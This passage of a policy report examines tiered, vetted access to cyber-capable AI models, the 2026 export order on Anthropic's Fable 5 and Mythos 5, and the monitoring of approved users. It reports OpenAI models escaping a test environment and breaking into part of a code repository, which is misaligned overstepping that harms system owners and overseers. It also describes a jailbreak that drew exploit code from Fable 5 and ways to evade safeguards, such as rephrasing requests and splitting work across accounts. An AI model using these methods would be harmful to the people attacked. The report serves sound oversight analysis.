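The foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would be exempt. Commenters had argued that covering them went beyond the 2021 order, but under the exemption a customer could seek the same company's services through a subsidiary abroad.

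Industry objected to the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, found "fatal flaws" in it and warned of harm to people who value the privacy of their personal and commercial data. The think tank ITIF supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer records would produce new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. In an earlier round of comments, some respondents said that attackers were skilled enough to evade identity checks.

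Together these objections are serious, since honest customers would hand over their data while capable attackers gave false names. The records could still help investigators after an attack, because a customer who gives a false name also leaves a payment source and IP addresses to trace, though an experienced attacker would disguise those too.

The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order that called for the AI-training reports.

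### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals.

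The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. Export rules normally apply to published categories of goods and technology, but such a letter lets the Bureau tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce uses these letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific parties in China. This one was unprecedented in its breadth. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States.

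The letter relied on a provision for interim controls on emerging technology and on a regulation about military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including civilians from countries outside that set.

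The government gave few reasons in public. The letter referred to the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users. A report by Amazon researchers led to the letter. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case write code to exploit one. Some anonymous accounts also mentioned a group linked to China, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the best case for acting quickly, which is that it was prudent to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities.

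Anthropic complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including two from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, although anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat the tests.

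Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, called this framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review doubted it, because someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers and never sees the weights or source code. The Bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the same rules exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

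### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for all users because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". By its own account, this withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people.

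The company now had to act on nationality, which its records did not contain. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that registration for a hosted model involves an email address, an IP address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality. Location would have been a poor substitute, because users can disguise it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country, and because the order also covered foreign engineers in San Francisco, including Anthropic's own.

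Many users were also not Anthropic's direct customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that the condition could apply to any internal tool, sales platform or automated agent that sent requests to the models. Suppose a bank in Ohio had built Fable 5 into its help desk. Anthropic would see requests from one American company, but the person typing might be an Indian employee in Columbus or a contractor in Manila. Only the bank could find out who was typing, and many banks would first have had to work out which of their tools used the model.

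The 2024 cloud rule would probably not have helped. It covered computers on which customers run their own software, not access to a finished model running on the developer's machines. Even if it had applied, providers would have verified account holders and major owners, not every employee who used the account.

These events complicate Egan and Heim's argument that network access is the more precise form of control. Anthropic could switch off a model worldwide within hours, but not for foreign nationals alone, because precise control depends on what the provider knows about each user. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* suggests that access to a hosted capability may be harder to regulate than software or physical goods. That fits the attempt to exclude foreign nationals, but not the decision to end the service altogether.

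### What changed before the order ended

The government first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the Bureau had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for them. The approval depended on the organisations' identities, which both Anthropic and the government could check.

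On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

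Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly sharing information about jailbreaks and misuse, setting aside staff and compute for joint research, and working towards a common industry standard. Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, coordinate on releases and disclose malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company did not meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

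None of Anthropic's four commitments involves checking users' nationality. The government had restricted who could use the models over a weakness in the safeguards, and it lifted the restriction after Anthropic changed them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers had also objected that the ban was hampering defensive work, which may have influenced the decision.

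### The reported access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations, so that they could test and secure their own systems. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

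Anthropic confirmed less than this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had seen no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The rest comes from Bloomberg's source, one unnamed person, supported by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. This is decent evidence that somebody outside the programme could use the model, but weaker evidence for the source's other claims: that the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, that it avoided offensive tasks so that nobody would notice, and that it could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,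 2026), a security executive said that if a random online forum had the model then China must have it too, but he offered no evidence.

His better point was that access for about 40 companies probably means access for thousands of people. Anthropic could examine each company carefully and still know little about the employees and contractors who would log in. The alleged gap was at one of Anthropic's own suppliers, which a check on the approved companies would not have covered. If the group really did avoid attacks, a system that looked only for malicious requests would also have missed it. To detect the access, someone would have had to compare the people using the model with a list of those allowed to.

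### Which conditions a grantor can check

| Condition | Evidence a grantor can use | What gets past the check | Cost in privacy and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Company registers, ownership records, restricted lists | A new company with a clean name | Modest for privacy; shuts out independent researchers and firms with thin records |
| Person | Identity document, matched to a face or a bank record | A login that changes hands after the check | Grantor stores identity documents; people without them lose access |
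| Nationality | Passport or immigration papers | A citizen who passes on the model's answers | Sensitive data from every user, citizens included; shuts out foreign staff |
| Location | IP address, billing address | A VPN, or a helper in an allowed country | Little for privacy; shuts out everyone in a country, whatever their purpose |

Limiting access by organisation is the most dependable condition, because much of the evidence is public and a company has contracts and a reputation to lose. A grantor can check a person's identity almost as well when the account opens. Confirming that the same person is still using the account a month later takes repeated login checks for thousands of employees. If the grantor leaves those checks to each approved company, it is relying on the company's word that they are done.

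A grantor can verify nationality only by checking every user, including citizens. A check that misclassified 1% of people would get a million wrong for every 100 million users. Employers are better placed to do this because they have usually seen their workers' identity and immigration papers. A grantor could ask them to sign a statement that only permitted staff will use the model. This might work for a few dozen defence contractors, but for a public product it would exclude individual subscribers who have no employer to sign for them.

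A rough check of a recipient's location is easy, but a reliable one is hard. Blocking a country's IP addresses stops casual users but not a determined group, and it also blocks the country's students and hospitals.

Egan and Heim's threshold would limit these costs for compute, because few customers buy enough to trigger a check. API access has no equally good threshold. A request for help with a cyberattack may use no more compute than a request for a recipe, so a laboratory that wants to check only its riskiest customers has to sort them by the capabilities they ask for.

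## Graded access to AI models for approved users

For cybersecurity work, Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted security teams use their models with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and ask for more evidence before removing more safeguards. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, calls this "differential access."

In an example published by OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for help with CVE-2025-55182, a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, either OpenAI flags the conversation as a possible cybersecurity risk or the model declines to write an exploit (code that attacks the flaw) and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a server runs a vulnerable version. For a user in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the model builds a vulnerable server and writes the exploit to demonstrate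 the attack. A security team may need that code to confirm that its own servers are at risk, but a criminal could use it to attack other people's servers.

A developer that keeps a model's weights can vary the safeguards by account. Anthropic mainly gives approved users the same models as other users, with fewer of the classifiers that block requests. OpenAI makes its general models refuse approved users less often and also trains specialised cybersecurity models that the public cannot use.

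### From a short list to an application form

At first, Anthropic chose the recipients itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, which it thought could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would use it for defensive security work. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their systems before other developers, possibly less careful ones, had similar models.

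In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

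Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access, which gave vetted teams reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Mythos. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and moved existing Glasswing members into the top tier. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models now block most cyber work, so many security teams need approval to do their jobs with them.

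In August 2026 OpenAI divided its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, by then called Daybreak, into a Blue tier and a Red tier.

Recipients are now much more varied than those on the original list. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that signageOS, whose software manages more than 180,000 digital screens and other devices, joined Anthropic's programme to check its code for flaws before each release. Digital signs can be targets for attackers. In October 2025, someone broke into another firm's system and put a false bomb warning on bus stop displays in Los Angeles.

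### Anthropic's three tiers

Each tier permits more dangerous work than the one before. Defense Access covers defensive tasks. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which a "red team" plays the attacker, with the system owner's permission, to find weak points. Specialized Access adds tests of systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets. The table lists the conditions in *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guidance for applicants.

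| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
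| People with access | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access. Running a power grid, for example, does not by itself qualify an electricity company for Specialized Access, the top tier. Applicants for that tier must list the tasks they could not do with Red Team Access. An organisation waiting for a decision on a higher tier can meanwhile use a lower tier that it qualifies for.

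In every tier, Anthropic bars mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unusable, often by flooding it with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bars any request with a "stated malicious intent", a rule that will mostly miss people who hide their intent.

Blocking a request is a stronger control than banning it in the terms of use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time under Red Team Access, including deploying ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) and testing high-risk safety systems. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks, so Anthropic relies more on choosing who gets access and on keeping records of their use.

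The seat limits are unusually easy to enforce because an administrator puts approved staff into a separate workspace, where Anthropic's software counts them. Every administrator of the organisation also takes up a seat, so a company with 20 administrators has 55 Red Team seats left for testers. If the total exceeds the limit, all of the organisation's workspaces lose the special access until the total is back within it. In the two upper tiers, the company may add only people from the team named in its application.

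These limits partly solve a problem with Mythos Preview, where approving roughly 50 organisations could have given thousands of people access. But Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's cheaper Team plan it applies automatically to every user in the organisation, whether or not they do security work.

### What evidence shows about an applicant

For Defense Access, an applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant then describes its security work and attests that staff need a second proof of identity to log in and that it replaces its API keys (the passwords that let software reach the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as the date for tightening login rules and ending long-lived keys in this tier.

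Red Team Access requires more controls, including company-owned devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. The proof of expertise depends on the type of applicant:

- A company's own red team needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard) or a paid scheme for outside bug hunters that has run for a year. It also names the team's leader and supplies staff qualifications, published work or a redacted test report.
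- A specialist testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws.
- A smaller firm without any of those items must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It also supplies a redacted contract, report or client reference from the last 12 months.

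Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a certification body's own directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Most of this evidence shows skill and a history of legitimate work, neither of which rules out bad intentions. But the requirements would considerably slow down a fake company, which would have to exist for a year, hire two qualified testers and produce plausible paperwork for a client. A state intelligence service could manage this, but an ordinary criminal gang would probably find it easier to steal an approved user's login, so the account rules matter as much as the certificates.

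Anthropic still relies on recipients' word that they are keeping to the central purpose limit. A red team may test only systems it has permission to test, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic doesn't ask to see every permission. It can read a tester's request to break into a server without knowing who owns the server or what the owner agreed to. It could require a signed authorisation for each target, as some penetration testers already collect from their clients, but someone would have to check thousands of them.

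Anthropic says it expects to wrongly reject some eligible applicants and to block some legitimate work by approved users. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

### Using the model for customers

Approval covers internal use by default, meaning security work on the recipient's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers independent research for public bug-hunting schemes, even though the software belongs to someone else. Work for a client is external use and needs separate approval for each service or product.

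Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of external use. In a managed service, the recipient's staff use the model and customers see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on the model but cannot instruct the model or see its raw output. In the third kind, customers can prompt the model themselves. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and, only under Defense Access, for constrained products, but it does not yet accept them for the third kind. A recipient can lose its place in the programme for serving customers without approval.

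Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, while someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less to work with. Anthropic applied this idea to its product Claude Security, which business customers can use to scan code they own with Mythos 5. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot chat with the model.

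This restricts what a customer can ask for, which is a more reliable control than a promise about why they are asking. Some risk remains, because a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker. The condition that customers scan only their own code is therefore very important, but it is hard to check because so much commercial software contains the same open-source components.

Customers can reach the programme through Google Cloud and Microsoft if they link their cloud account to an Anthropic account, so that the approval attaches to the right organisation. Amazon's Bedrock service was more difficult because it did not support human review of safety flags, which Anthropic requires by default. By 1 December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), verified US public-sector teams could use the newer Mythos 5.2 through Bedrock in Amazon's government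 cloud if they met additional eligibility conditions. This was the first place where approved customers could use Mythos on work covered by US arms-export rules.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI has two tiers of access. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and requires separate approval with stronger verification. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who they are when they log in.

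The tier also determines which models a recipient can use with fewer refusals. Blue covers several general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's flagship, Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. Red covers Astra and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval beyond Red. A Blue user who moves from GPT-6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, goes back to standard safeguards, so the newest model is not always the most useful one for a defender.

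OpenAI ties access more closely to particular pieces of work than Anthropic does. It approves an organisation or workspace and, for API customers, a project. The reduced safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for the approved project or staff, and in OpenAI's coding tool the user also has to switch them on before making a request. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, an API request that doesn't specify a tier gets standard safeguards. With earlier models, it could get the highest tier available to the project.

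A bank might have one API project for its public chatbot and another for its security team. If approval applied to the whole account, a customer could get the chatbot to write attack code. Under Daybreak, the bank enables access only for the security project, and a programmer who forgets to turn on the setting gets an unnecessary refusal instead of an accidental exploit. Anthropic's separate workspaces serve much the same purpose, although its Team plan has no equivalent. Neither design stops an authorised employee from turning the setting on for the wrong reason.

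OpenAI also forbids recipients from reselling access, building it into products or letting outside users reach it through their own systems. A security company that wants to serve clients this way has to go through a separate partner programme. Recipients may test other people's systems only with explicit permission, which raises the same difficulty as Anthropic's rule on authorised testing.

OpenAI is trying to build part of the purpose limit into GPT-6 Cyber itself. Its announcement of 5 November 2026, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that earlier OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during the summer and broke into part of a major online code repository, and that the new model's training included a simulation of that incident. Such training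 could stop a model from attacking a neighbouring system that its user never mentioned, but it gives much less protection against a user who lies about which systems are in scope.

### Anthropic's test of the tiers

Anthropic tested whether the tiers make a measurable difference. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation over several stages. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards, for a total of 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security gives these results:

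| Access | Trials that the safeguards blocked | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the trial | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) also reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, the condition that represents Specialized Access. The rate under Red Team Access was almost the same, at 68%. (Fifty pass-or-fail trials cannot produce 67.6%, so that figure must come from a different number of trials or another scoring method.) On these tasks, therefore, moving from Defense to Red Team Access makes far more difference than moving from Red Team to Specialized Access. Anthropic's other conditions for the top tier presumably concern actions that the benchmark doesn't include, such as interfering with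 a power grid.

The result for Defense Access is encouraging because the safeguards will still stop most attempts at a complete operation if an attacker gets into the lowest tier with a false story. Without graded access, a single mistaken approval would give the attacker access to everything.

The samples are small, though. If the 50 trials were independent, four successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. They weren't fully independent, because the model tried each challenge five times, and all four successes could have come from one easy challenge. Finding no blocks in 50 trials under Red Team Access is consistent with a block rate of up to about 6%. All four unblocked trials under Defense Access succeeded, so the blocking protected the targets, rather than any lack of ability in the model.

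The reported totals for "blocked at some point" also don't separate early blocks from late ones. A safeguard that stops the model at the second of ten stages does much more than one that acts at the ninth, when the user may already have a working exploit and only need to finish by hand.

The totals also do not show how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate work. The challenges resemble attacks, so under Defense Access a block is usually the right result, and a filter that refused everything would score perfectly. To measure wrongful blocks, Anthropic would have to run the same safeguards on ordinary defensive tasks, such as sorting alerts or taking apart a captured virus, and count the refusals.

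The test doesn't measure determined evasion either. An attacker can rephrase a request, spread an operation over several accounts, or have the model write harmless-looking pieces and assemble them elsewhere. Outside testers have generally beaten such safeguards when they had enough time, although newer ones tend to take longer. Anthropic ran the test on Opus 5.5, but every tier also includes the Mythos models, which are stronger at cyber work. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* points out that the figures come from the company's own evaluation, not an independent audit.

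OpenAI has published a different measure, the share of requests that a model complies with. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives the rates, which TechRadar could not verify, as 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, 2.0% for the same model under Daybreak Blue, 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The requests were probably mainly higher-risk tasks, such as writing exploits, that OpenAI intends only for Red. TechRadar describes them as the kind that defenders usually make, but if so, Blue would be almost useless to its intended users.

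Anthropic has measured attacks that get through, while OpenAI has measured security professionals being turned away. An applicant choosing between the programmes, or a regulator judging them, would want both figures for every tier, since either one is easy to improve by worsening the other.

### Laboratories as gatekeepers

Even with a well-designed tier, a private company decides who gets access. In June Axios described the AI laboratories as a new power centre in cybersecurity, where advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. The consulting firm Booz Allen, a Glasswing participant, says that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, work that would previously have taken a larger team several months. The firm has an interest in promoting this result, but if the claim is roughly right, a competitor without the model would struggle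 to match its prices.

The first choice of partners shows how this can affect a market. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11% in March after news of Mythos got out, because investors feared that AI would reduce demand for their products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the launch partners Anthropic named about two weeks later. The other five, including Okta and Zscaler, were not, although some may have been among the 40 or so organisations it didn't name.

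Justin Beals, who runs the security start-up Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations cleared to use such tools become valuable targets, and that access without continuous compliance checks is "just a slower version of the same risk". He wanted outsiders to be able to verify who had access and how they used it. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

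The laboratories may be exaggerating the danger. A restricted model is good publicity, and it is also a product. After the free credits, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that, according to sceptics, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, withholding Mythos Preview may have protected the public less than Anthropic implied. But benchmark scores can overstate what a member of the public could do with GPT-5.5, which would refuse an ordinary user's request to exploit the React flaw.

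The laboratories' main reply is that restriction is temporary and that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had them. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards a week later and opened the three tiers in October. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and it argues that the risk of reducing safeguards is justified because defenders need wide access to the best models.

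They also point to free help for defenders who could not pay for it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits. Two days after it opened the tiers, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme for defenders of critical infrastructure and free security scans for open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The scans let a project benefit from the strongest models without needing approval to use them.

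Results so far support the claim that limited access can do a lot of good. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher, since only some partners answered its survey. The reported figure is the partners' own count, and it covers flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Anthropic said in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

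These replies justify limiting access better than they justify letting the laboratories set the limits. The criteria published in October improve on a private list, because a rejected firm can at least see what it lacked. But Glasswing members entered the top tier without fresh approval for the models they already used, so the organisations that Anthropic chose before publishing any criteria kept the best access. Applicants cannot appeal to an outside body, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

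Letting a government make the decision also has drawbacks. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Under Specialized Access, the government already helps review applicants, which could be awkward for a foreign electricity company that doesn't want American officials studying its security team.

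When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic also suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might be the best place for such work in the medium term. That body could also review rejected applications and publish figures on who gets access and how long they wait. Either company could allow this review and reporting without giving up control of its model.

### Biology

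Approval for cyber work doesn't loosen safeguards in other areas. A hospital security team with Red Team Access is subject to the same biology safeguards as any other customer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with protections that send some high-risk biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is sensible because a certificate in penetration testing isn't evidence that someone should get help with a biological virus.

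Biologists face the same problem as security teams, because research on how a pathogen evades vaccines can help both vaccine designers and people who want to cause an outbreak. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence less restricted models. Like the first version of Anthropic's cyber programme, it was for selected institutions and had no public tiers.

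Some of the cyber conditions would transfer well to biology. A developer could check a laboratory's registration, limit the number of seats, keep reduced safeguards off by default and give outside customers only finished results. Evidence of purpose would have to come from a different source, because a penetration tester can get permission from a server's owner, but a pathogen such as influenza has no owner who could give it. The nearest equivalent is probably approval from a university's biosafety committee, which reviews planned experiments with dangerous organisms but doesn't normally review the questions researchers put to an AI model.

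A mistaken approval could also do more harm in biology, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while a software company can often write and distribute a patch within days of learning about a flaw. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for the lowest tier of biology access than the identity check, description of work and account security that Anthropic accepts for Defense Access.

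## Monitoring what approved users do with a model

After a developer approves someone to use a model with fewer safeguards, it can learn what they do with the model only by recording and examining their requests. For example, a tester at a security firm with Red Team Access, the middle tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, might ask the model to break into a client's payroll server. Even if the firm and its certificates are genuine, Anthropic doesn't know whether the client agreed to the test.

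### From a request to a reviewer

Anthropic receives each request with its account, workspace and time. For its strongest models, it keeps the prompt and the answer for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out this rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies on every platform that offers the models.

Classifiers score each exchange as it happens by how closely the text resembles forbidden work, and a high score triggers a response. At OpenAI, the system may block the request, slow it down or send it to a different model, and the model may decline to help. OpenAI warns members of its Daybreak programme to expect refusals from both the system and the model, including for requests too ambiguous to complete safely. A member who thinks a block was wrong can contact support with the request's ID, time and error text, and a short redacted description of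 the task.

Other checks run later and examine many requests together, because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. An espionage campaign may consist of steps that each look like routine computer administration.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read a stored conversation. If the software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep.

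### What a reviewer can infer about purpose

A reviewer who opened the payroll conversation would see the server's address, the tester's instructions and the code the model wrote. The reviewer could compare these with the firm's application, which names the testing team and describes its work. A draft ransom note would be enough to establish a violation, since Anthropic forbids extortion in every tier.

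Most conversations contain nothing that clear, and the client's consent is in a contract the reviewer hasn't seen. The reviewer can ask for the contract, but the firm may have promised to keep its client's name secret. The reviewer also can't see what happens to an exploit after the tester copies it out of the conversation.

A user's own account of their work is weak evidence of what they are doing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. The attackers had told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, so anyone who read only one session would have found a plausible explanation for the activity.

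It is easier to detect when someone else has taken over an account. Sudden use at night, from a new country and on unfamiliar systems, suggests theft whatever the purpose of the work.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Suppose a developer has approved 10,000 users and 10 of them misuse their access. Its filter catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 9 misusers and about 100 of the 9,990 honest users. Only about 8% of the flagged users are misusers, and suspending everyone flagged would cut off about 11 honest users for every misuser.

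This is the base-rate problem. The base rate is the share of users who are misusers, here one in a thousand. When it is that low, even a small error rate among honest users produces more flags than all the misusers do.

The table shows how three changes of invented size would affect the result. Vetting keeps out half the misusers, narrower permitted uses cut wrong flags from 1% to 0.2%, and a second reviewer confirms 90% of flagged misusers and clears 95% of flagged honest users. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions of a person.

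| Case | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are right | Misusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| With stricter vetting | 4.5 | 100 | 4% | 0.5 |
| With narrower permitted uses | 9 | 20 | 31% | 1 |
| With a second review | 8.1 | 5 | 62% | 1.9 |
| With all three | 4 | 1 | 80% | 1 |

Vetting makes each flag less likely to be correct, because the filter wrongly flags as many honest users as before but has fewer misusers to find. The programme is still safer, since half as many misusers get in. A developer that judged the programme only by the accuracy of its flags would wrongly conclude that vetting had made it worse.

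Narrower permitted uses make monitoring easier because honest work looks less like an attack. A request to build an attack tool is out of place under Anthropic's Defense Access but routine under Red Team Access, so the same filter should make fewer mistakes in Defense Access, the lower tier. However, honest testers who need such tools have to apply for the higher tier or do without.

Adding a second review improves the accuracy of the flags most, but nearly one more misuser goes undetected. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, but both read the same ambiguous text. The gain would probably be smaller unless the reviewer had other evidence, such as the client's signed permission.

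### Misuse that the laboratories have found

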